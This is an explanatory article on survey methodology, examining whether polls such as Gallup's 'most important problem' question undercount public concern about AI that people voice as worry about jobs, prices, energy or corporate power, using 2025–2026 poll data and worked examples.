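# Measuring public concern about AI when people express it as concern about jobs, inequality, energy or corporate power

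## What does it mean for concern about AI to appear under another name?

Concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to measure in opinion polls because people may express it as concern about jobs, inequality, electricity bills or the power of large companies. The usual American measure of public priorities is an open question about the country's most important problem, which the polling company Gallup has asked for more than eighty years. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, updated through the year, shows that about 1% of adults name technology. Yet in November 2026 the side opposing data centers, the buildings full of servers on which AI runs, won 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The survey question may miss concern about AI that people express in other words, or there may be little such concern.

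### From an interview to a table

Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance company expects to lose her job to software her employer is testing, which reads claim forms. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" If the clerk had been in the sample and answered "jobs", the interviewer would have gone on to ask how she rated economic conditions in the country, without asking what was threatening the jobs.

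A coder then reads the clerk's answer and assigns it to a category so that similar answers can be counted together. Gallup's July list has nearly fifty categories, including "Unemployment/Jobs", "Gap between rich and poor", "Corporate corruption", "Energy/Lack of energy sources" and "Advancement of computers/technology", but none specifically for AI. Her answer belongs under "Unemployment/Jobs", so in the published table she is among the 1% of adults in that category.

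Scholars who follow opinion over decades often work with a coarser version of Gallup's results. The Policy Agendas Project's *Gallup’s Most Important Problem Data Codebook* (2015) gives the rules for one academic archive, which sorts the results into about twenty broad topics such as Labor, Energy, and Science & Technology. Each entry gets "one and only one" content code. The archive also rescales the percentages because respondents can name more than one problem. July's answers added up to 133%, so a problem named by 1% of adults would make up about 0.75% of answers.

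The clerk said "jobs" and didn't mention AI, so the interviewer had no reference to AI to record. The coder made no mistake, and nobody can tell from rereading the answers that the clerk was concerned about AI.

### Three people with the same problem

The clerk has AI in mind but names only its effect. Her colleague tells the interviewer that AI is taking office jobs. This is a linked mention, an answer about another problem in which the respondent gives AI as a cause or as part of it. An explicit mention is an answer that names AI, data centers or the technology itself as the problem. A coder could defend filing the colleague's answer under either jobs or technology. If the coder chooses jobs, the table won't show the mention of AI, but a later coder can still find it in the interviewer's transcript.

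A warehouse supervisor says he is worried about jobs. Software has taken over part of the work at his company, but he blames imports and has never connected his worry to the software.

The table counts all three people under jobs, but only the clerk and her colleague are worried about AI, so only they represent concern about AI that the survey has missed. Even if an economist correctly traced the supervisor's troubles at the warehouse to software, that would not show what the supervisor worries about or what he would ask his representative in Congress to do.

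Learning one more fact wouldn't necessarily change the supervisor's mind either. In three studies reported in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, told people about potential job losses from automation. They kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs. The studies are older than today's AI systems, and the finding concerns opinions about trade and immigration, not worry about technology. A campaign in 2026 might persuade the supervisor, but it would then have created a concern that he didn't have before, and an earlier survey would have been right not to find one.

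Pollsters face a similar difficulty when they ask about AI directly. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, reports that in March 2026, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI. Only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the general question should have drawn the larger number. Most likely, the mention of AI affected the answers. It may have reminded some people of a worry they already had and suggested one to others. The clerk needed the reminder, and the supervisor, if he said yes, would be responding to the suggestion.

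### Five things that "concern" can mean

Everyday talk of "concern about AI" runs together several things that survey researchers try to keep apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How readily an issue comes to mind, and how much it weighs when a person judges politics | The clerk thinks of AI whenever a candidate talks about the economy. |
| Importance | The weight a person gives an issue, whether or not things are going badly on it | A veteran cares most about national defense, though he thinks the country is safe. |
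| Problem status | How far conditions or policy are from what a person wants | A commuter thinks the roads are terrible but never votes on them. |
| Position | What a person wants done | The clerk supports a law requiring notice before software replaces staff. |
| Attribution | What a person believes causes a problem | A homeowner thinks data centers have raised her electricity bill. |

The gap between importance and problem status matters most for reading Gallup's question. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that researchers had been confusing the two, and he set out the difference in a formula. Each person *i* gives each issue *j* a weight, b<sub>ij</sub>, and the weights add up to 1. That is importance. The distance between what the person wants, S<sub>ij</sub>, and what the person gets, Q<sub>j</sub>, is the size of the problem. In its simplest version, the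 degree to which an issue is an important problem is the product of the two:

b<sub>ij</sub> × |S<sub>ij</sub> − Q<sub>j</sub>|

The most important problem is the issue with the largest product of weight and distance. Suppose the clerk gives AI a weight of 0.2 and prices a weight of 0.4. On a ten-point scale, things are 8 points from where she wants them on AI and 5 points away on prices. AI scores 1.6 and prices score 2.0, so she answers "prices", although she sees a bigger gap on AI. In this case she is naming a problem that is bigger to her, not expressing concern about AI under another name. She would mention AI only if the question left room for her other worries.

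Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings drew strikingly similar answers. They concluded that both mostly reflect problem status and that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". The word "important" is also ambiguous. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguished people who name the issue that matters most to them from people who name the one they think is highest on the national agenda. A clerk in the second group might say "immigration" because it has been on the news all week.

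The salience of an issue can also change while people's concern about it stays the same. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, gives the example of a pandemic that temporarily draws people's attention away from immigration without easing their worries about it. Many people may therefore still care about an issue that few mention in a given month.

### Ways of asking

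Gallup's question is open-ended, so respondents answer in their own words and coders sort the answers afterwards. Pew Research Center (2026) used the same format in July 2026, when it asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues led by a wide margin, and many people specifically mentioned prices. Open-ended questions have the major advantage of not suggesting issues to respondents, but the results depend on which word happens to come to mind first.

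A closed list gives respondents a fixed set of issues to pick from or rank, so they don't have to think of AI unaided and no coder has to classify their answers. But people may respond to an item they would never have raised themselves. Lists and open questions can therefore produce different results without either being faulty.

Researchers measure the effect of a question's wording with a split-ballot experiment. They randomly assign respondents to groups, give each group a different version of the question, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, income, party and everything else, so a difference larger than sampling error can be attributed to the wording. When the versions describe the same issue differently, or give different arguments about it, the study is called a framing experiment. For example, a researcher could tell one group that data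 centers raise electricity bills and another that they make a few companies too powerful, and then ask both about the same law.

*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) noted that few Americans named global warming or the environment when asked the standard question about the country's most important problem. It showed that a new version of the question revealed more concern. This precedent makes it reasonable to look for concern about AI that the standard question misses, but it is not evidence of how much there is.

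### Four other names for AI

An issue label is the name under which a person voices a concern or a coder records it. Analysts of the 2026 midterm elections mostly looked for concern about AI under four such labels.

People express concern about AI as concern about jobs when they fear that it will replace workers, hold down wages or leave fewer openings for the young. They express it as concern about inequality when they believe that owners and investors will keep the gains while everyone else bears the losses. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* presented Blue Rose's polling this way. AI raises concern about energy because data centers use a lot of electricity and many people blame them for higher bills. It raises concern about corporate power because of the technology companies' wealth and political spending.

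Some of these labels are more closely tied to AI than others. A person who complains about technology companies may be thinking of social media, and many things affect an electricity bill. Data centers accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and electricity prices rose 6.9% that year. These figures don't show how much of the price increase was due to data centers.

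Niquette and Cook (2025), in *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried*, reported on a village council meeting in Lordstown, Ohio, where a developer wanted to build a data center. "I don't have the money to pay a bigger electric bill," a 78-year-old retiree told the council. Everyone in the room knew he was objecting to the data center. If he had said the same thing to a pollster over the telephone, a coder would probably have filed it under the cost of living. Even in context, his words show concern about the data center's costs but don't show what he thinks of AI itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) called the facilities fault lines in a broader fight over AI. That may be true of the politics even if some opponents object to data centers for other reasons.

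### The hypothesis and its rival

By the end of 2025, some analysts expected AI to matter in the midterms mainly by making other worries worse. Niquette and Cook saw signs of a backlash in that November's state and local elections that could amplify concern about the cost of living and the job market. GZERO Media reported that Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in the politics of 2026, amplifying anxieties about the economy without dominating the campaign on its own. He thought voters would encounter AI through two issues, data center development (including electricity prices) and the protection of workers.

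Blue Rose Research made the stronger claim in its deck that voters do not experience AI and the cost-of-living crisis as separate issues but "see one unified threat". The published tables do not establish this. The questions about affordability come from a December 2025 survey, those about AI and jobs come from March 2026 surveys, and none of the questions is about whether AI has made life more expensive. The deck does show that many people hold both worries, but the claim that they see them as one threat is the firm's interpretation.

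"Background music" is also a broader idea than missed concern. If AI makes employers slower to hire, it could make the warehouse supervisor more anxious even if he never thinks about AI. Daponte-Smith would then have been right about the economy's effect on the campaign, but even a careful survey would find no missed concern in the supervisor. The narrower claim, that polls undercount people who are worried about AI, requires respondents themselves to connect AI with the concern they name. If they do, many should mention AI when asked why they gave an answer such as "jobs".

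The rival view is that AI ranks low because most people give it a low priority. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, told The Verge in April 2026 that AI and data centers were not rising to the top when people said what was on their minds, "at least not yet". He argued that the leading issues leave limited room for another, and that a new issue needs more acute concern behind it than AI had nationally. Blue Rose's own ranking gives this view some support. In January 2026, AI came 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other.

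People can hold a firm position on AI but give it little weight when choosing a candidate. Mills reported that, after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, but his respondents also placed AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard from voters who felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, but who were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. His description fits neither view neatly. In Blue Rose's polling, 57% of Americans agreed that the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. Someone with that feeling has no obvious word for it to give an interviewer. AI may be part of the feeling, but even a follow-up question might not separate AI from the rest.

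## What does the "most important problem" question measure, and why does AI barely register on it?

George Gallup developed the question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" in the 1930s, and pollsters have used it ever since. In 2011, Yeager and colleagues counted more than 450 surveys that had asked it since 1950. Voting researchers use the answers to learn which issues matter to people when they judge candidates. Media researchers compare them with news coverage to test whether the press sets the public's agenda. Researchers who study government treat the totals as a record of what the public wants legislators to attend to.

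In 2008 the New York Times concluded from answers to the "most important problem" question that the economic slowdown was "the issue most on the minds of Americans". Yeager and colleagues pointed out that this conclusion assumes the question correctly identifies the problems Americans consider the nation's most important, and that people think most about those problems. Anyone who reads Gallup's 1% for technology as proof that Americans aren't thinking about AI makes the same assumptions.

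The question's wording could keep AI out of the results in four ways. "This country" excludes dangers to the world as a whole, "today" excludes harm people expect later, "problem" excludes anything that is going well, and "most important" invites a single answer.

### How the issue that matters most can go unnamed

Wlezien's formula scores each issue by multiplying its weight by its distance, and a person's most important problem (MIP) is the issue with the highest score. An interviewer learns which issue came first, but not how high it scored or how close the others came.

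Suppose a high school teacher cares about three issues. The weights she gives them add up to 1, and the distances run from 0 (exactly what she wants) to 10.

| Issue | Weight | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| AI | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |

AI matters more to the teacher than either of the other issues, but she answers "the cost of living". If the interviewer accepts a second answer, she says "health care". If every adult in the country had her weights and distances, AI would matter most to everyone, and Gallup would report that 0% named it.

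Her answer can also change when her view of AI does not. Suppose prices ease and her distance on the cost of living falls from 9 to 6. Its score drops to 1.8, and she now names health care. If health care then improves by two points, its score also drops to 1.8, and she names AI, even though AI's score has not changed. Wlezien made the same point about real politics: "Give us peace and we need to look elsewhere for our MIP."

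A modest change in the teacher's distance on AI could have the same effect. If it grew from 5 to 7, AI's score would be 2.8 and AI would move from third place to first. People differ, so the share naming AI would change less abruptly than her answer. Even so, the share of people naming an issue can stay near zero through a long rise in concern and then climb quickly.

None of this shows that many Americans resemble the teacher. Someone who gives AI a weight of 0.02 and never thinks about it would also answer "the cost of living". So Gallup's 1% is compatible with either widespread concern about AI or very little.

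The model offers a possible reason why AI might score low among people who care about it. Distance can refer to government policy or to conditions in the world, and Wlezien thought that people more often have conditions in mind. Much of the worry about AI is about conditions that do not yet exist. An employee who expects to lose her job in three years still has it, so if she judges by present conditions, her distance on AI may be short. An enthusiast who uses AI all day could give the subject a large weight and have no complaint. Wlezien noted that people rarely object when conditions are better than they wanted, for example by complaining that the environment is too clean. They are therefore unlikely to name an issue that is going well, however much they value it.

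### Do the answers follow conditions?

Wlezien tested his argument by comparing Gallup's results with independent measures of conditions between 1973 and 2000. For the economy, he used an index of leading economic indicators. For foreign affairs, he used the percentage of Americans who disliked Russia minus the percentage who liked it, as a rough guide to how threatened people felt. More people named economic problems when the economy weakened, and more named foreign ones when dislike of Russia grew. He had no direct measure of importance, so the variation in answers that conditions didn't explain could only give an upper limit on how much importance had changed.

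The evidence is better for the economy than for foreign affairs. The survey that asked about Russia dropped the question in 1994, and Wlezien carried that year's figure forward to 2000. He acknowledged that the measure was imperfect because it covered only one source of threat.

The share of people who name a problem also depends on how serious other problems are. In January 2020, Gallup found that 8% of adults rated economic conditions as poor and 10% named an economic problem as the country's most important. By July, with the Covid-19 pandemic under way, 33% rated economic conditions as poor, but 9% named an economic problem. Many Americans had presumably become more worried about the economy but named another problem they considered worse, so the most-important-problem series alone would not have shown the increase in worry.

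In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of adults gave Gallup an economic answer, which left little room for other problems. By September 2026 the figure was 31%, so economic answers crowded out other problems far less. Mentions of AI still competed with complaints about the government, which 30% of adults named, and with immigration, which 10% named.

Replacing "problem" with "issue" should in principle help, because an issue can be important without going badly, so the teacher could name AI as her most important issue. But Jennings and Wlezien found that answers about issues are at best "slightly closer" to a valid measure of importance. Their study predates today's concern about AI, so it doesn't show how AI would fare, but it makes it unlikely that the word "problem" in Gallup's question is what keeps AI at 1%.

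### What Gallup's 2026 table rules out

Gallup might count concern about AI under several categories in its table besides technology. The results from March to September 2026 were as follows, in percentages of adults.

| Category | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment/Jobs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
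| Gap between rich and poor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wage issues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corporate corruption | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 |
| Energy/Lack of energy sources | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 0 | <0.5 | <0.5 |
| High cost of living/Inflation | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Economy in general | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| The government/Poor leadership | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |

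The first six categories are narrow and cover the topics where analysts expect concern about AI to appear. In September, technology, jobs, the gap between rich and poor, and wages added up to 5%. Energy and corporate corruption were each less than half a percentage point. So even if everyone who gave one of these answers was thinking of AI, they would make up about 6% of adults.

That limit is generous because it counts every complaint about wages or corrupt companies as a complaint about AI, and counts people twice if they named both jobs and inequality. However, Gallup's rounding could hide up to two more points across the six categories. The limit also varies from month to month. In June, when jobs and inequality each reached 3%, the same sum was between 9% and 10%.

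Any larger amount of relabeled concern would have to be in the broad categories. They are big enough to contain it, since the cost of living, the economy in general and the government together drew 54% in September. For the total to reach 20% of adults, all the narrow answers and more than a quarter of the broad ones would have to be about AI. Some of the broad answers surely are. A homeowner who blames a data center for her electricity bill would probably say "the cost of living", and a voter angry that Congress has not regulated AI might say "the government". But people can be angry at the government for many other reasons, and we can't tell from the table which answers are about AI.

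A few answers about AI could also have gone into "Other non-economic", which had 5% in September. Fuel and oil prices had another 4%, but there is little reason to connect those answers with AI.

The 6% figure is an upper limit only on the concern that people expressed under one of the narrow names. The high school teacher's concern about AI does not appear under any name in the table. She answered "the cost of living" because that was what she was thinking about, and Gallup recorded her answer correctly. There could be many people like her without any category containing more hidden AI answers.

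### How precise is 1%?

Gallup gives a margin of sampling error of ±4 percentage points for its July 2026 poll of 1,200 adults. That margin describes results near 50%, where sampling error is largest, and the error is much smaller for results near zero. Applying the published margin to a result of 1% would give a range of −3% to 5%, which includes impossible negative values.

The margin for a small percentage can be worked out from the published one. A simple random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of about 2.8 points at 50%. Gallup's is larger because weighting the sample to match the population costs some precision, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 600. With *n* = 600 and *p* = 0.01, the usual formula gives

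1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8 of a point either way. The formula works poorly this close to zero. A version designed for small shares, the Wilson interval, puts the true figure between roughly 0.5% and 2.2%.

In a sample of 1,200, 1% is about 12 people, and a result below 0.5% is fewer than 6. The rise in the technology category between July and August could therefore reflect the answers of a handful of respondents, too few to show the start of a trend.

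Few people volunteer technology as the country's most important problem, and the run of monthly results shows this better than any one month. A table that Gallup (2026) published with its May poll goes back to November 2025, and the technology category doesn't exceed 1% in any month from then until September. If 2% of adults would have given such an answer throughout, eleven results in a row at or below 1% would be very unlikely, so sampling error doesn't explain the low figures.

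Other open-ended questions of this kind also produce a stable set of familiar answers. Since 2023, Washington University in St. Louis has asked 10,492 people to name the "single" most important problem. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that thirteen terms, including "cost of living", "economy" and "inflation", ranked among the twenty most common in all six rounds of the survey. A new subject has to displace one of these to be noticed. Gallup has also asked its question in 107 countries. Its press release on the study, *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), lists "technological disruption" among the pressures on governments, but the public's own top answers were the economy, work, governance and safety.

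### Asking about the future instead

Global warming once scored as low as technology does now. In a September 2009 poll by CBS News and the New York Times, 1% of Americans gave an answer related to the environment. Yeager and colleagues suspected that people cared more than this but saw global warming as a problem for the future or for the whole world. They also thought some people might not mention a grave danger because they expected society to deal with it in time.

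They tested this in three split-ballot experiments. The first used an internet panel recruited in person at randomly selected homes. In September 2009, the researchers randomly assigned each of 906 panel members to one of four versions of the question, and they counted only the first problem each person mentioned.

| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
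|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

With the last wording, people named global warming and the environment more often than any other problem. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November produced nearly the same result, a rise from 2% to 21%.

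The third experiment tested which words made the difference by giving each of 3,486 online panel members one of twelve versions of the question. Asking about the world instead of the country raised mentions of the environment by about 10 points, and asking about the future instead of today raised them by about 6. Adding "if nothing is done to stop it" raised them by only about 2 points, and changing "important" to "serious" had no detectable effect. The panel was not a random sample of Americans, but its members responded to the wording much as people in the other two surveys did.

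The gains were small when the question was still about the country. When asked which of the country's future problems would be the most important "if nothing is done to stop it", 8% of respondents mentioned the environment. The version that lifted global warming to 25% asked about the world instead. It also raised mentions of other worldwide dangers, with terrorism going from 2% to 10% and overpopulation from 0% to 5%. That version may work less well for AI, because worry about jobs or electricity bills is largely worry about one's own country.

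In a sense, the new wording changed the subject. Yeager and colleagues recommended asking both questions, because people can care about today's problems and future ones at once. They didn't claim that the traditional question was flawed. They also had some evidence that respondents took the future problems seriously. In the telephone survey, 76% of respondents wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such problems. Of these, 24% had named global warming or the environment, compared with 11% of those who wanted less effort.

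The experiment, often used as a model for finding hidden concern, found concern that people had not mentioned. There is no reason to think that respondents who said "the economy" in 2009, during a severe downturn, meant the climate. If AI resembles global warming in this respect, a better question would identify people like the teacher, who care about AI but have a more pressing problem to report. It would not show that people who gave answers about jobs or prices had meant AI.

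No published survey appears to have asked Americans the future-oriented question and counted AI. The Political Psychology Research Group's page *Priority*, by Stanford researchers who worked on the experiments, reports the result for the environment but gives no figure for AI. Gallup used to ask a related question about the most important problem facing the nation 25 years from now. When it came directly after the traditional question, it drew more answers about the environment and fewer about the economy. Because Gallup's question is about the country, it may measure concern about AI better than the question about the world.

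Repeating the experiment for AI would cost little. Until someone does, the rise from 1% to 25% can't serve as an estimate of how far AI would rise.

### The precedent of nuclear war

Researchers faced a similar puzzle over nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick wrote a 1986 article on the perceived threat of nuclear war and open survey questions. Yeager and colleagues cite it among studies showing that changing the format of the most-important-problem question can change the answers.

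*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments conducted since 1945. The typical American expected a nuclear war to destroy everything, and about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, though they said the idea frightened them when asked directly.

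Their views on policy were much firmer than their daily worry would suggest. Seventy-seven percent supported a freeze on nuclear arms by both sides, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. In the terms used for AI, nuclear war had low salience for most people, but their position on it was clear. Measuring only how often people thought about nuclear war would have missed the breadth of support for a freeze.

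Wlezien's model can explain this pattern. Nuclear war would have had enormous consequences but had not happened, so a person judging by present conditions could find nothing wrong. The same reasoning might apply to people who fear that AI will cause great harm. It fits less well with a resident who objects to a data center already being built nearby.

The precedent also gives little reason to think that quiet concern turns into political pressure. Fiske found that most people did nothing about nuclear war beyond saying they favored a freeze. They did not write to their representatives, join organizations or sign petitions. She found no evidence that people expected such actions to have any effect. Voting on a local ballot measure about a data center takes much less effort and gives people a direct say in the result, which may be one reason voters can act decisively on a subject they rarely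 mention to pollsters.

### Room for more than one answer

If AI is often a person's second or third problem, letting people name several problems should make it show up more often. Gallup already accepts more than one answer, but respondents make little use of this. The categories in September added up to 133%, so at least two-thirds of respondents gave answers in no more than one category. The teacher would have had to name three problems for her concern about AI to be recorded.

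In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked what candidates for Congress should discuss. Voters can want to hear about an issue without thinking it is the country's most important problem, so people could more readily name AI here than in response to Gallup's question. But respondents were still asked for one issue, and economic issues came out ahead.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, comes closer to a proper test. On December 4–8, 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to "list up to 5 problems" facing the United States and the world that they would like the government to work on in 2026. Only 3% (27 people) gave an answer in the category "Technology/social media/AI", and some of them may have been writing about social media. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

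Gallup's figure for technology that month was 1%, so the larger number of answers may have brought out some additional concern. Other subjects gained far more. Unemployment and jobs reached 14% in the AP-NORC poll, against 2% in Gallup's poll the following month, and wages reached 8%, against 1%. Many Americans evidently consider jobs and pay serious problems without putting them first. Far fewer seem to feel that way about AI, or at least few think of it when they list problems.

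This is evidence against the view that AI ranked just behind the leading issues for a large part of the public. The teacher would have listed AI, but in December 2025 at most a few percent of adults did. The comparison is imperfect, however. Most people took the AP-NORC poll online, where they could think before typing, while Gallup interviews by telephone. AP-NORC also asked what the government should work on, so someone who dreads AI but sees no role for government in addressing it might leave it out. The poll also took place almost a year before the midterm elections, so it can't show how people felt by the time they voted on data centers.

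The five-answer format also raises the limit on how many people could be expressing concern about AI under another label. Jobs, wages, income inequality, energy, reform of finance and business, and technology added up to 34% in the AP-NORC poll, compared with about 6% for the similar categories in Gallup's September table. The share of adults who named at least one of these problems must be lower than 34%, because some named two or more, but it could still include many more people with AI in mind than Gallup's 6%. Gallup's limit applies only to the problem people consider most important, and we can infer little from it about their lesser worries.

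AP-NORC's results also show people giving a new name to what is probably much the same worry. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), the brief on the poll, reports that mentions of inflation fell from 29% in December 2024 to 17% a year later, while mentions of the cost of living or personal finances rose from 8% to 18%. The two figures together barely changed, but someone who followed only the first would think that Americans had become much less concerned about prices.

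Readers can spot that substitution because both names are about prices, but an answer such as "jobs" doesn't show whether AI is behind the concern. A longer list also doesn't capture the concern of people who worry about AI when the subject comes up but don't think of it while filling in the five spaces.

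## How much does the result change when AI is offered on a list?

Including AI on a closed list reminds people of it, but the result also depends on which other issues are listed and how many each person may pick. In polls that listed AI between December 2025 and September 2026, from 1% to 16% of respondents picked it, and much of that range comes from how the questions were set up.

### What the list settles in advance

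People rarely choose an issue that isn't on the list. In July 2026, the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) asked 1,776 registered voters about the most important issues facing the country. Its published answers cover 26 issues, and AI is not one of them. The percentages add up to about 300, so people picked about three issues each, but only 1% chose "other". A voter worried about AI probably chose a related issue instead, such as income inequality (10%) or cybersecurity (5%).

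Whether the question makes issues compete matters just as much. In a survey RMG Research conducted for Napolitan News Service (2025) in the first week of December 2025, voters named the most important political issue in a few words, and 39% gave an answer about the economy. In another Napolitan News Service survey that week, voters rated issues one at a time, and 80% called the economy "very important", compared with 74% for health care and 70% for inflation. People can call every issue very important when they rate each one separately, so a high rating for AI on such a question would be weak evidence that they prioritize it over other issues.

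### From 1% to 16%

Navigator Research, a project of the Democratic polling firms Global Strategy Group and GBAO, has produced both the lowest and the highest of these figures. Its advisers include people from the AFL-CIO, EMILY's List and other progressive groups (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). In a December survey, voters could pick up to five of 22 priorities for the president and Congress, and 7% picked AI, the same share as for vaccines and for censorship of free speech (Navigator Research, 2025, *2025 Wrapped*). By September, the figure had risen to 16% (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

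Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in closely fought House districts for their single top priority, and 1% chose AI. Including second choices raised the figure to 2%.

Two other polls, taken within three weeks of each other, measured how many people had AI among their top two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports 6% of voters in a poll run by the online magazine The Argument. *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), from Echelon Insights, a firm founded by Republican pollsters, reports 4%.

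The table compares these results. The "random" column shows how often people would pick an issue if everyone used all their picks and chose at random.

| Poll | Question | Sample | Issues listed | Picks | AI | Random | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, Dec 4–8, 2025 | "most important for the President and Congress to focus on" | 1,000 registered voters | 22 | Up to 5 | 7% | 23% | 57% |
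| Navigator Research, May 5–14, 2026 | "most important issue that Congress should make a top priority" | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | 23 | 1 | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| Same survey | First and second choices | Same | 23 | 2 | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| Jain, May 29–June 3, 2026 | Top two issues | 3,008 registered voters | – | 2 | 6% | – | – |
| Echelon Insights, June 11–14, 2026 | "biggest issue facing the country today" | 1,012 likely voters | 16 | 1 | 1% | 6% | 29% |
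| Same survey | First and second choices | Same | 16 | 2 | 4% | 13% | 46% |
| Boudreau, Sept 2026 | Priorities for the president and Congress | National survey | – | As in December | 16% | – | 60% |

In Navigator's December and May surveys and in Echelon's, AI got between about a sixth and a third of its random share. Navigator let voters pick up to five issues in December but only one in May, so AI's drop from 7% to 1% doesn't show that it lost ground. The same applies to the cost of living, whose drop from 57% to 16% doesn't mean that Americans had stopped worrying about prices.

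Navigator was repeating its December question, so the rules don't explain AI's nine-point rise to 16%. If the list was still about as long, AI went from less than a third of the share it would get if people chose at random to about 70% of it. The leading issues barely moved, with jobs and the economy at 44% both times. Navigator's national surveys usually have about 1,000 respondents, and chance would very rarely produce a nine-point change in samples of that size.

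Some of the increase may come from people picking AI because they heard politicians discussing it, which is slightly different from picking it because it worries them. In December, 7% named AI among the issues that Trump and Republicans in Congress were most focused on. By September, 19% said they were focused on it.

### Expecting extinction and ranking something else

According to Jain, 27% of voters in The Argument's poll said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and a quarter of all voters said so without ranking AI among their top issues.

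These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and put AI in their top two. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but people who thought extinction likely seem to have been hardly any more likely to list AI.

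The article's title says that these voters "don't care", but a top-two question can't show that. The high school teacher cares more about AI than about prices or health care, but she would have named those two because she thinks things are going worse there. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and compared it with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. Another possibility is that many respondents don't firmly believe that extinction is likely. They can tell a pollster that it is without giving anything up, whereas ranking AI means leaving out another issue.

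Voters can also have a strong opinion about AI's local effects without ranking AI as a top national issue. In the Echelon Insights poll, 62% of voters opposed building an AI data center in their community, including 44% of all voters who opposed it "strongly", but only 4% put AI among the country's two biggest issues.

### How best-worst scaling works

A longer list gives respondents more alternatives to AI, but few people can rank forty issues. Best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff, breaks the task into small choices. Respondents see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, then do the same with other sets.

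Suppose the teacher ranks five issues from the biggest problem now to the smallest: the cost of living, health care, AI, crime and abortion. She sees them four at a time.

| Issues on the screen | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living, health care, AI, crime | Cost of living | Crime |
| Cost of living, health care, AI, abortion | Cost of living | Abortion |
| Cost of living, health care, crime, abortion | Cost of living | Abortion |
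| Cost of living, AI, crime, abortion | Cost of living | Abortion |
| Health care, AI, crime, abortion | Health care | Abortion |

The simplest score for an issue is

(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) ÷ times shown

Each issue appears on four screens. The cost of living scores 4/4, or 1, and health care scores 1/4, or 0.25. The teacher never picks AI as most or least important, so it scores 0. Crime scores −0.25 and abortion −1. AI ranks third, but if she could have picked only one issue, her answer would have shown just the cost of living.

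Now add the warehouse supervisor, who doesn't worry about AI. His order is the cost of living, crime, health care, abortion and AI.

| Issue | Teacher | Supervisor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Health care | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.125 |
| Crime | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| AI | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Abortion | −1.00 | −0.25 | −0.625 |

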